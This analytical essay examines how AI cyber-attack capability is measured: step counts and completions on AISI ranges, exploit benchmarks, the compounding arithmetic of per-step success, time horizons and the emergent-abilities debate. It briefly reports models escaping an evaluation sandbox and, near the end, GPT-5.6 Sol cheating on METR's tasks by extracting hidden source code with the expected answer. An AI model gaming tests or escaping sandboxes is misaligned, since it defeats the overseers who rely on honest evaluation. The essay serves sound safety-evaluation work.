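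Weighting steps by human time would help if people and models found the same steps hard. Otherwise it replaces one arbitrary choice with another. It also requires the evaluator to estimate a time for every step. No set of weights is right for every reader, since a defender may care most about the first step that does damage.

### Why runs stall

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones using slightly fewer tokens than any other model in AISI's comparison. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI cautioned that it could have stalled because it lacked either skill or endurance. The difference matters because a better scaffold might fix poor endurance but is less likely to supply a missing skill.

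Lee and Brumley thought that the stalls on ExploitBench reflected a limit on reasoning. They argued that if turns had been the problem, most of the stalled runs would have used all 300, and most did not. But a model that gives up early also leaves turns unused. The researchers also tried prompting models to continue. With this prompting, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs. None of the public models reached the top of the ladder this way.

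Kang and colleagues tested the same idea over 2,000 turns with two newer open-weight models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without intervention, the models stopped before using all their turns in 93% and 97% of runs, respectively. The researchers then told them to continue whenever they stopped. If a model kept stopping, the software restarted it from a summary of its work. The model also had to record any conclusion that something was impossible as unproven.

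On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, this raised MiMo's pooled score from 32.4% to 67.0%. MiMo ran its own code on five of them, up from none. So part of its apparent lack of skill was a tendency to stop early. A report that treated the original stopping point as the model's limit would have considerably understated the danger.

Extra turns also yielded less as runs went on. In a simpler version of the experiment, covering all 41 flaws, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. The models' explanations for stopping were also unreliable. In 83% of its runs, DeepSeek called some capability impossible in at least one summary. In the cases that the researchers could compare with other runs, it went on to achieve the capability it had called impossible about a tenth of the time.

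Zhang and colleagues ran Cybench both with and without guiding questions, which suggests a way to investigate why an agent stalls. An agent that finds the flag only with the questions probably has the skill for the last step but cannot work out the route on its own. On a cyber range, an evaluator could start a fresh run at the step where the agent got stuck. If the agent then completes that step, something other than a lack of skill stopped it the first time.

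### Tasks with no set route

AISI could list the 32 steps of The Last Ones in advance because it has a planted route. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no obvious list of steps to count. Counting steps can also give an agent that finds a shortcut less credit than one that slowly follows the expected path, even if the shortcut gets the agent closer to the goal.

Agents often depart from the expected path. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 software flaws. Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 tasks but used the flaw the designers intended on only 157 of them. Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags and used the intended flaw for 15, so more than half of its captures came by another route. ExploitGym's main score counts only captures that use the intended flaw, which makes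 sense for measuring a particular skill, but another route would serve an attacker just as well.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench uses attack trees, which record what an agent must have done before each step becomes possible. A tree can give credit along several branches, but only those its designers thought of. ExploitBench's flags are more flexible because they test what an agent has gained, regardless of how. This works well for exploits, where researchers broadly agree on what an attacker needs to gain along the way. Flags would be harder to use on a large network, where the same access might be vital on one route and useless on another.

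Another option is to score only the outcome. Cheng and colleagues also used SCONE-bench, which adds up the simulated money that an agent steals from 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer funds). Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-highest scorer. The total is easy to understand and doesn't depend on how the agent got the money. But near misses add nothing to it, so a model that was close to its first theft would score the same as one that had made no progress.

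## Why small gains per step can produce a sudden first completion

Suppose an attack has n steps that an agent must pass in order. The agent passes each step it reaches with the same probability p, and a single failure ends the run. The chance of completing the attack is p^n. The chance of passing step k is p^k, because the agent must also pass every earlier step, so the average number of steps passed is p + p² + … + p^n, which equals p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p).

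The table applies both formulas to a task of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones. The last column gives the chance of at least one completion in ten runs.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps (of 32) | Completion rate | Chance of a completion in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52.4% | over 99% |
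| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% | over 99% |

The failure rate per step halves from each row to the next, and the average number of steps roughly doubles. The completion rate climbs from less than one in a thousand to about one in five, so a ten-run test goes from almost certainly recording no completions to probably recording at least one. Someone who watched only for completions would see nothing for a long time and then a sudden danger, although the agent had been improving steadily.

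A 1% relative gain in p multiplies the completion rate by 1.01^n. With n = 32, the completion rate rises by about 37%, compared with 32% if the gains did not compound. The absolute effect depends on the starting point. At p = 0.90, a 1% gain lifts the completion rate from 3.4% to 4.7%, while at p = 0.95 it lifts it from 19.4% to 26.6%. This arithmetic holds whether such a jump belongs to the model or to the measure, which researchers dispute in the debate over "emergent" abilities.

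### How long a task an agent can finish

The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this result to argue that single-step tests can hide progress. An agent that passes 98% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. At 99%, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the task length H that an agent can finish with probability s is approximately −ln(s)/(1 − p), so halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length.

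For the task length that a model completes half the time to double from 10 steps to 20, 40 and then 80, its success rate per step, p, has to rise from 93.3% to 96.6%, 98.3% and 99.1%. Progress seems to be slowing down when measured per step, even though it is exponential when measured by task length.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks an agent can complete. The agent that has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task can manage only 22 steps if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

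The formula also works with time in place of steps. METR and AISI both estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate.

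### An illustration using The Last Ones

If all 32 steps were equally hard, we could calculate p from a model's average step count, and then the completion rate from p. The next table does this for four of the published averages. It only illustrates the formula, since nobody has shown that the steps of The Last Ones are equally hard or independent.

| Model | Average steps | Implied p | Implied completion rate | Observed completions |
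|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models, July | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Every model finished less often than we would expect from its average number of steps if all steps were equally hard. The failed runs also got further than expected. Mythos Preview passed about 220 steps in its ten runs. Its three completions account for 96 of them, which leaves an average of about 18 for the seven failed runs, compared with an expected 13. Failed runs averaged 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 15 for Kimi K3, compared with an expected 12 for both. This suggests that some of the later steps are harder.

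Ten runs can't establish this for any one model. If Opus 4.6 had a completion rate of 22%, it would have about a 9% chance of finishing none of its ten runs. The averages are uncertain too. With equal steps, the standard deviation of a single run's step count would be about 11, so an average over ten runs would have a standard error of about 3.6 steps. For Opus 4.6, averages within one standard error of 16 steps correspond to completion rates from 11% to 35%.

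The evidence against equal, independent steps is stronger when the rows are combined, because every row falls below its predicted number of completions. The implied rates predict about 25 completions in the 50 runs, and the models managed 17. If those rates were correct, a total of 17 or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time. The assumption is therefore probably wrong for this range, though we can't tell from these totals which steps are the hard ones.

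### Unequal steps and bottlenecks

When the steps differ, the completion rate is the product of their pass probabilities. The order of the steps doesn't affect that product, but it greatly affects the average number of steps completed.

An attack might have 16 easy steps, each of which an agent passes 99% of the time, and 16 hard ones, each of which it passes 91% of the time. The agent completes the attack 19% of the time regardless of the order of the steps. However, it completes an average of 21 steps if the hard ones come last and 11 if they come first. Two agents with very different average step counts on two different ranges could therefore finish equally often.

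An agent's chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of passing each step, so it can't be higher than its chance of passing the weakest step. If an agent passes one step only 10% of the time and the other 31 steps 99% of the time, it finishes 7% of its runs. Making those 31 steps perfect would raise that only to 10%, whereas raising the weak step to 50% would raise it to 37%. A step where most runs stop, and which therefore determines whether the agent completes the task, is called a bottleneck step.

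The record is most misleading when there is a step near the end that the agent cannot pass. In the table below, that is step 28. The last two columns show the results once the agent can pass it as easily as the other steps.

| Chance of passing each other step | Average, step 28 impossible | Completion rate | Average, step 28 no harder than the rest | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 0% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
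| 95% | 14.2 | 0% | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 98% | 20.6 | 0% | 23.3 | 52.4% |
| 99% | 23.5 | 0% | 27.2 | 72.5% |

From the top to the bottom of the second column, the agent's average rises by 15 steps, but no run finishes. If the agent then learns to do step 28, its average rises by less than four steps, while its completion rate goes from zero to 72.5%. This jump is hard to foresee from the average but much easier to foresee from the individual runs, because 76% of those in the bottom row stop just before step 28.

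Something similar may have happened on AISI's Cooling Tower range, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the network but the newer version sometimes finished. The sandbox on ExploitBench may be another bottleneck, since Mythos Preview usually ran its own code after escaping.

In early 2026, a forecaster who had only Opus 4.6's average of 16 would have struggled to predict the first completion. If all the steps were equally hard, that average implies that the model should already have been finishing about one run in five. If there was a bottleneck late in the task, the first completion could have been far off, or it could have depended on a single skill that the next model happened to have. Ten runs without a completion could not settle which was true, but knowing where those runs stopped would have helped.

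### Correlated failures

The formula p^n also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, some runs probably go well from start to finish, while others go wrong early and never recover. For example, an agent that misunderstands the layout of a network will carry that mistake into many later steps.

This kind of correlation makes completions more common for a given average pass rate. Suppose half of an agent's runs have a 99% chance of passing each step and the other half have a 91% chance. If every run had the mean chance of 95%, 19% of runs would finish. With the split, 39% finish, nearly all of them from the half with the 99% chance. Such correlation therefore can't explain why the models finished The Last Ones less often than their averages imply. If it was present, the later steps must have been hard enough to outweigh it.

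Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for correlated failures in 23,392 runs of ten open models on office and programming tasks, and found that repeated runs were systematically not independent. They also detected "meltdowns", in which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorderly, in up to 19% of a model's runs. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious plans. Their detector measures only how mixed the last few tool calls are, so it may also count agents that were sensibly changing their approach.

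Their results also give reason not to treat the time a task takes a person as a count of steps that are equally likely to fail. Partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing, even though the longest tasks in both groups would take a person at least two hours.

### Retries, recovery and token budgets

So far a single failed step has ended the run, but real agents can often try again. Suppose an agent notices every failure, the failures do no lasting harm, and a second try is as likely to work as the first. If it passes 90% of steps on the first try, it passes 99% within two tries. On a 32-step task, allowing one retry per step raises its completion rate from 3.4% to 72.5%. Better error checking can therefore have the same effect as a large gain in skill, and a scaffold can provide some of that checking.

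With unlimited retries, the token budget limits how many steps an agent can complete. An agent that succeeds on half its tries needs an average of 64 tries to complete 32 steps. If its budget covers 40 tries, it completes 20 steps on average and almost never finishes all 32. It finishes 3% of runs with 50 tries, 55% with 64 and 97% with 80. The threshold is still sharp, but now the same model can cross it with a larger budget.

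This is consistent with AISI's finding that completing The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens, or nearly a million per step. An agent with a smaller budget can still increase its step count, but it doesn't have enough tokens to finish.

Averaging over many tasks hides the threshold for each one. On short cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI suggests that such curves rise smoothly because each larger budget is enough to complete some additional tasks. Success on any one task can therefore change abruptly even when the average for the whole test suite rises smoothly.

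Extra tokens don't make every run succeed. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. As they raised the budget on difficult tasks, the cost per success fell and then rose. AISI expected the rise because later tokens go partly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve at any budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones within the 100 million tokens allowed, at a high average still below 32. Something other than the budget probably stopped that version's unfinished runs.

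An agent also has to know that it has failed. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they did not. The effect of this feedback was smaller on a software benchmark and not statistically significant on three other benchmarks. Presumably, agents can check their own work on some tasks. Failed steps in a cyber attack, such as a rejected login, may often be obvious, but an agent can hold a false belief about the network for hours without noticing.

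Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied what an agent needs to recover from a mistake. They froze agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, edited the record of what had happened, and let another model continue from the same point. The new model got 51% of the next few entries right when a neutral note was added to the record, and 66% when the note truthfully identified the mistake and gave the correct value. In a separate comparison, they rewrote the record to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, and performance fell from 50% to 44%.

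The agents in that experiment had made the errors themselves, and the researchers falsified only the record. Agents also lose track of their mistakes when no one alters the record. In the original runs, 393 of the 1,074 tasks that agents declared finished still contained a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully entered. In a long cyber run, if the summary that replaces part of the record lists a failed step as done, the agent loses its main reason to return to that step.

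### An experiment on execution alone

Measuring p in a realistic attack is hard because the steps differ and the agent has to plan as well as act. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes both problems. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common English words. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The step was the same every turn, and the model needed no plan or outside knowledge.

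The researchers tested models of different sizes from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3. In the main experiment, the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the small ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

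A constant pass rate that gave even odds of passing all 15 turns would be about 95.5%, noticeably worse than the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell over the course of a run. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall was not simply due to early errors carrying forward. The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers with almost no errors when they did either alone. The errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

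Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because the model's own mistakes remained in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length did matter, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue text in the style in which it began, so a history full of errors makes more errors likely.

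Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Their working showed that they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern, and the software removes the working from earlier turns, which may leave less to imitate. Telling models to check their previous total did not reliably solve the problem.

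In a final test, the researchers gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95% per word, so a difference that almost no single-step test could detect would account for a fivefold difference in length.

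Adding up numbers is very unlike attacking a network. The addition task has only one correct route, and one slip ruins the total for good, while an intruder can often go back. Sinha and colleagues tried to connect their result to more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. The experiment is better evidence that p can fall during a run than of how far p falls in any particular attack.

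### What later work has changed

The finding about reasoning models was too optimistic as a general rule. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, each with one or two failed solutions. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the new answers tended to resemble the failed ones in structure. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The effect was much smaller for the strongest models. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 52% to 18%, but cut GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%.

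In the running-sum experiment, a reasoning model could ignore its old answers and calculate the next one afresh. In the other experiment, the model read a failed solution to the same problem it was solving, so it had more reason to reuse parts of that solution. An agent retrying a failed step of an attack is closer to the second case, so its second try may be less independent of the first than the retry calculation assumed.

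How quickly accuracy falls also depends on what each step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes models that could keep a written counter over a long run when each step only added one, though models of the same family fail at the running sum.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula p^n on nine models, most of them now old. Of three possible curve shapes, the formula's geometric decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

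In one of Mittal's tasks, agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each one in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two or four links, and 87% of the time with eight. If its success rate per link had stayed constant, doubling the length would have squared its chance of success, so it should have completed 76% of the chains with 16 links, but it completed only 13%. Extrapolating from the shorter chains would have greatly overestimated the agent's performance.

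Mittal also found that showing a model less of its history made performance fall faster, whereas Sinha and colleagues had found that it helped. In the running-sum task, the latest total holds everything the model needs, so older turns can only hurt performance. In other tasks, older turns contain information the model will need again. A scaffold that shortens the history might therefore raise or lower p, depending on what it discards.

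Evidence from longer, more realistic tasks suggests instead that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier assumption that the rate is constant. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of reaching time t without failing as exp(−(t/λ)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and declines over time if k is below 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

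With k at 0.6, an agent would succeed on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% time horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate. On tasks a quarter as long, it would succeed 74% of the time instead of 84%. Completions of very long tasks should therefore appear earlier than the simple formula predicts, though rarely at first. Ord cautions that a different curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better, and that the two curves give very different predictions for very short and very long tasks.

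A declining failure rate can be consistent with the falling accuracy that Sinha and colleagues and Mittal measured. METR's data come from many different tasks, and a given model is better suited to some than others. As tasks get longer, the model fails the unsuitable ones first, so its remaining successes come increasingly from tasks it is good at. The measured failure rate would then decline even if the rate within every run were constant or rising. The average over many tasks is therefore a weak guide to one fixed attack such as The Last Ones, and the points where that attack's runs stop are more informative.

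## What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a gain on a stated measure that is larger than people expected from the earlier trend. Anyone who claims a jump therefore has to state the measure, the earlier trend and the period over which the gain occurred. If they leave any of these out, readers can reasonably disagree about whether the results show a jump.

Suppose a measure H, such as a model's time horizon, has been doubling every d months. If the trend continues, H will grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) over the next t months. If H actually grows by a factor of G, its new level is G/2^(t/d) times the level on the trend, and H has reached it d × log₂(G) − t months early.

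How large a jump seems can depend heavily on the trend it is compared with. Suppose a capability grows fourfold in six months. If it had been doubling every 8 months, the expected gain was 1.7-fold, and the new level arrived ten months early. If it had been doubling every 4.7 months, the expected gain was 2.4-fold, and the new level arrived a little over three months early. AISI made both of these estimates for its cyber tests, one in November 2025 and the other in February 2026, so the same evaluator could judge the same gain differently three months apart.

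The period matters because gains build up between tests. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an evaluator who tests once a year should expect an almost sixfold gain each time, which would look abrupt on a chart without being unusual. Individual models also scatter around any trend. If they usually land within half a doubling of the line, a model that beats it by 40% is within the normal range.

### Three tests for a jump

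The first test is whether the jump also appears on a continuous measure, meaning one that can register small improvements. If completions go from none to several while the average number of steps completed keeps rising at the same pace, the model has probably crossed a threshold during ordinary progress. The harm to victims would be the same, but a forecaster tracking the step counts would have had some warning.

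A gain should also appear on other tasks. Success on one cyber range might depend on a single bottleneck step, or on training data that happened to resemble that range. Both explanations are less plausible if the model also does much better on tests that other people built. Those tests have to differ enough to count as separate evidence, since two ranges with the same bottleneck largely measure the same thing.

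The last test is whether the gain exceeded what people had forecast. The best evidence is a forecast with a number and a date, written down before the result. A trend line is weaker evidence because someone can fit a curve to past results without predicting that the trend will continue.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The case for checking a continuous measure comes from a dispute about how language models improve with size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They plotted test scores from several model families against training computation. On an arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters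 or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This conclusion requires scores to stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then climb, which the results show. It also depends on the premise that models with flat scores are not improving, which the critics disputed.

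Wei and colleagues had noticed the weakness themselves. On six tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answers rose with size, even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. They doubted that this was the whole explanation because sudden gains also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter rather than a long string that must be exactly right.

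*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. The paper assumes that a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size. It argues that many tests give credit only if every token is right, which turns the smooth rise into a sharp one, just as p^n does for a multi-step attack. It adds that a small test set will often record a low success rate as zero.

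"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent jumps in capability can come from the choice of metric. In its tests, GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance rose suddenly with model size when only exact answers counted as correct, but smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. A larger set of questions showed that even the small models gave exact answers more often than chance.

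Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match and the other only for picking the right option. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric. These experiments show that a metric can create a sudden gain and that some well-known gains arose this way. They don't show that every sudden gain did, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim so.

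In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some jumps that did not go away. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and compared them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. Performance improved steadily on some tasks as loss fell, but on others, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

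Du and colleagues rescored the multiple-choice exams with two continuous metrics: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). The turning point remained under both, so continuous metrics do not show steady progress on every task.

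Anyone who knows the turning point for a task can still estimate when a larger model will reach it, because loss falls fairly predictably as developers add computation. But no one knows where the turning point is until a model has passed it. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens, so it does not carry over to other developers' models.

Both sides had mostly looked at one trained model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that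 mostly could not. The share of copies in the successful cluster grew gradually with model size.

With a single copy at each size, performance improved steadily with size for some random seeds and suddenly for others. Suppose that 20% of copies succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one copy of each has a 48% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, a 44% chance of seeing no change and an 8% chance of seeing the ability disappear. The researcher could not tell from any of these results that the chance of success had tripled.

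The clusters could have been another product of all-or-nothing marking, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each sum by the model's loss on its worst token, and still found two clusters. They then tested two small Qwen2.5 models on MMLU. Training language models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they reset the existing models' final layers to random values and continued training, 80 times for each mix of data.

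When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the smaller model scored almost zero. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The models' loss at 10% also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

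The clusters differed mostly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A sudden gain can therefore be real and still have a mundane cause. Something similar may happen with cyber agents. MiMo-V2.6-Pro went from no finished exploits to five on ExploitBench largely because software kept it from stopping early.

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. A metric can make steady progress look sudden, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic, but some tasks have a turning point even on a continuous metric. The chance that a newly trained model acquires an ability can also rise steadily, even when each model either has the ability or lacks it. Checking a continuous measure is therefore worthwhile for dangerous capabilities, but it will not always give a warning.

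Like the researcher with one copy of each size, evaluators of frontier models normally have only one trained version of a model to test, because that is all the developer releases. Ten runs of Mythos Preview measure how much that version varies between attempts, but not how another version trained the same way would have done. It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models. In the MMLU experiment, the larger of the two Qwen models was already much more consistent than the smaller one, and both were tiny by current standards.

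### Cyber time horizons in spring 2026

The spring 2026 results are a good example for the three tests because AISI had already published a trend on a stated measure. AISI estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate on its suite of short cyber tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models at each date.

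AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 8 months and then 4.7 months, may not cover the same period. The second period starts in late 2024, but AISI does not say when the first one starts, so the choice of starting date could explain part of the difference.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Sonnet 4.5 came out about six months before Mythos Preview. A model that started at 16 minutes and followed the trend for six months would have reached 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in every run. Sonnet 4.5 may have started somewhat below the trend line, but it would have had to start very far below it to explain the gap.

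The size of the jump is much less certain than its direction. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and if a model hardly ever fails, we can't tell at what task length it would start to. If we treat the six long tasks as a random sample of long tasks, solving all six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, well below the 80% that the time horizon requires. To rule out a rate below 80%, the model would have to solve 17 out of 17 long tasks. AISI also has few human timings for the six tasks.

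The token cap is another limitation. AISI keeps it because success rates without it are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time with the cap, and solved the sixth every time without it. Recent models make the best use of extra tokens, so the cap probably made the jump look smaller than it was. But a model that needs fewer tokens than its predecessor will also have a longer time horizon under the cap, even if the older model could have done the same tasks with more tokens.

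The trend before Mythos Preview does not seem to depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check wouldn't reveal a problem that affects all the models alike, such as a wrong estimate of how long the hardest tasks take.

The gain holds up fairly well on the first test. A time horizon can rise by small amounts, although AISI calculates it from pass-or-fail results on individual tasks. Step counts on The Last Ones also rose, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22, but AISI's trend estimates do not cover step counts, so there is no way to tell whether a six-step increase was unusual.

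The gain also appeared on other cyber tasks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws to run its own code, and no public model had done this with any flaw. The evidence of a jump in software engineering is weaker. AISI calculated that METR's time horizons for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months, and that adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. One new point has limited influence on a fitted line. If the line had been fitted to ten evenly spaced models, a change of this size would mean that Mythos Preview's time horizon was about 40% (half a doubling) above the trend. That could be ordinary scatter, so the jump may have been largely specific to cyber tasks.

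The third test is harder to apply because AISI said that its curve was not a prediction. In May it also could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Later models have not settled this because they have been difficult to place on any trend. When METR (2026) tried to measure the software time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

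### Zero Energy

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September. Their results differed completely on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered sections, for corporate systems, management and research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The protections include a dedicated computer for administrators and automated security software on the machines.

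The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research section, which it proves by recovering a particular credential. AISI gave the agents this objective and no further guidance.

| Model | Finished runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
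| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Press coverage focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the model's typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, the probability that both failures would be Sol's by chance is 1 in 78. GPT-6 Astra's true completion rate on this range is at least 72%, using the same kind of 95% interval as for The Last Ones. This is much stronger evidence of a difference than the three completions against none that separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6.

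The binary milestone doesn't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, since both finished every time, but continuous measures show that GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time and cost 61% less. An evaluator who stopped measuring after the first solve would miss this improvement, which matters for estimating how many attackers could afford to use such a model.

The completions are limited evidence of what the models could do against a real network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team watched the network or responded to the attack, so the test could not show whether the models would have avoided detection. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines' software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to navigate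 but also fewer ways in.

AISI also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. The mistake weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside. It weakens the comparison between models much less, because Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

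The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. But those ranges had planted routes, so models had less need to do original research on them. Sol's failures on the same range as the Astra models are better evidence of a change than the absence of this behaviour on the earlier, easier ranges.

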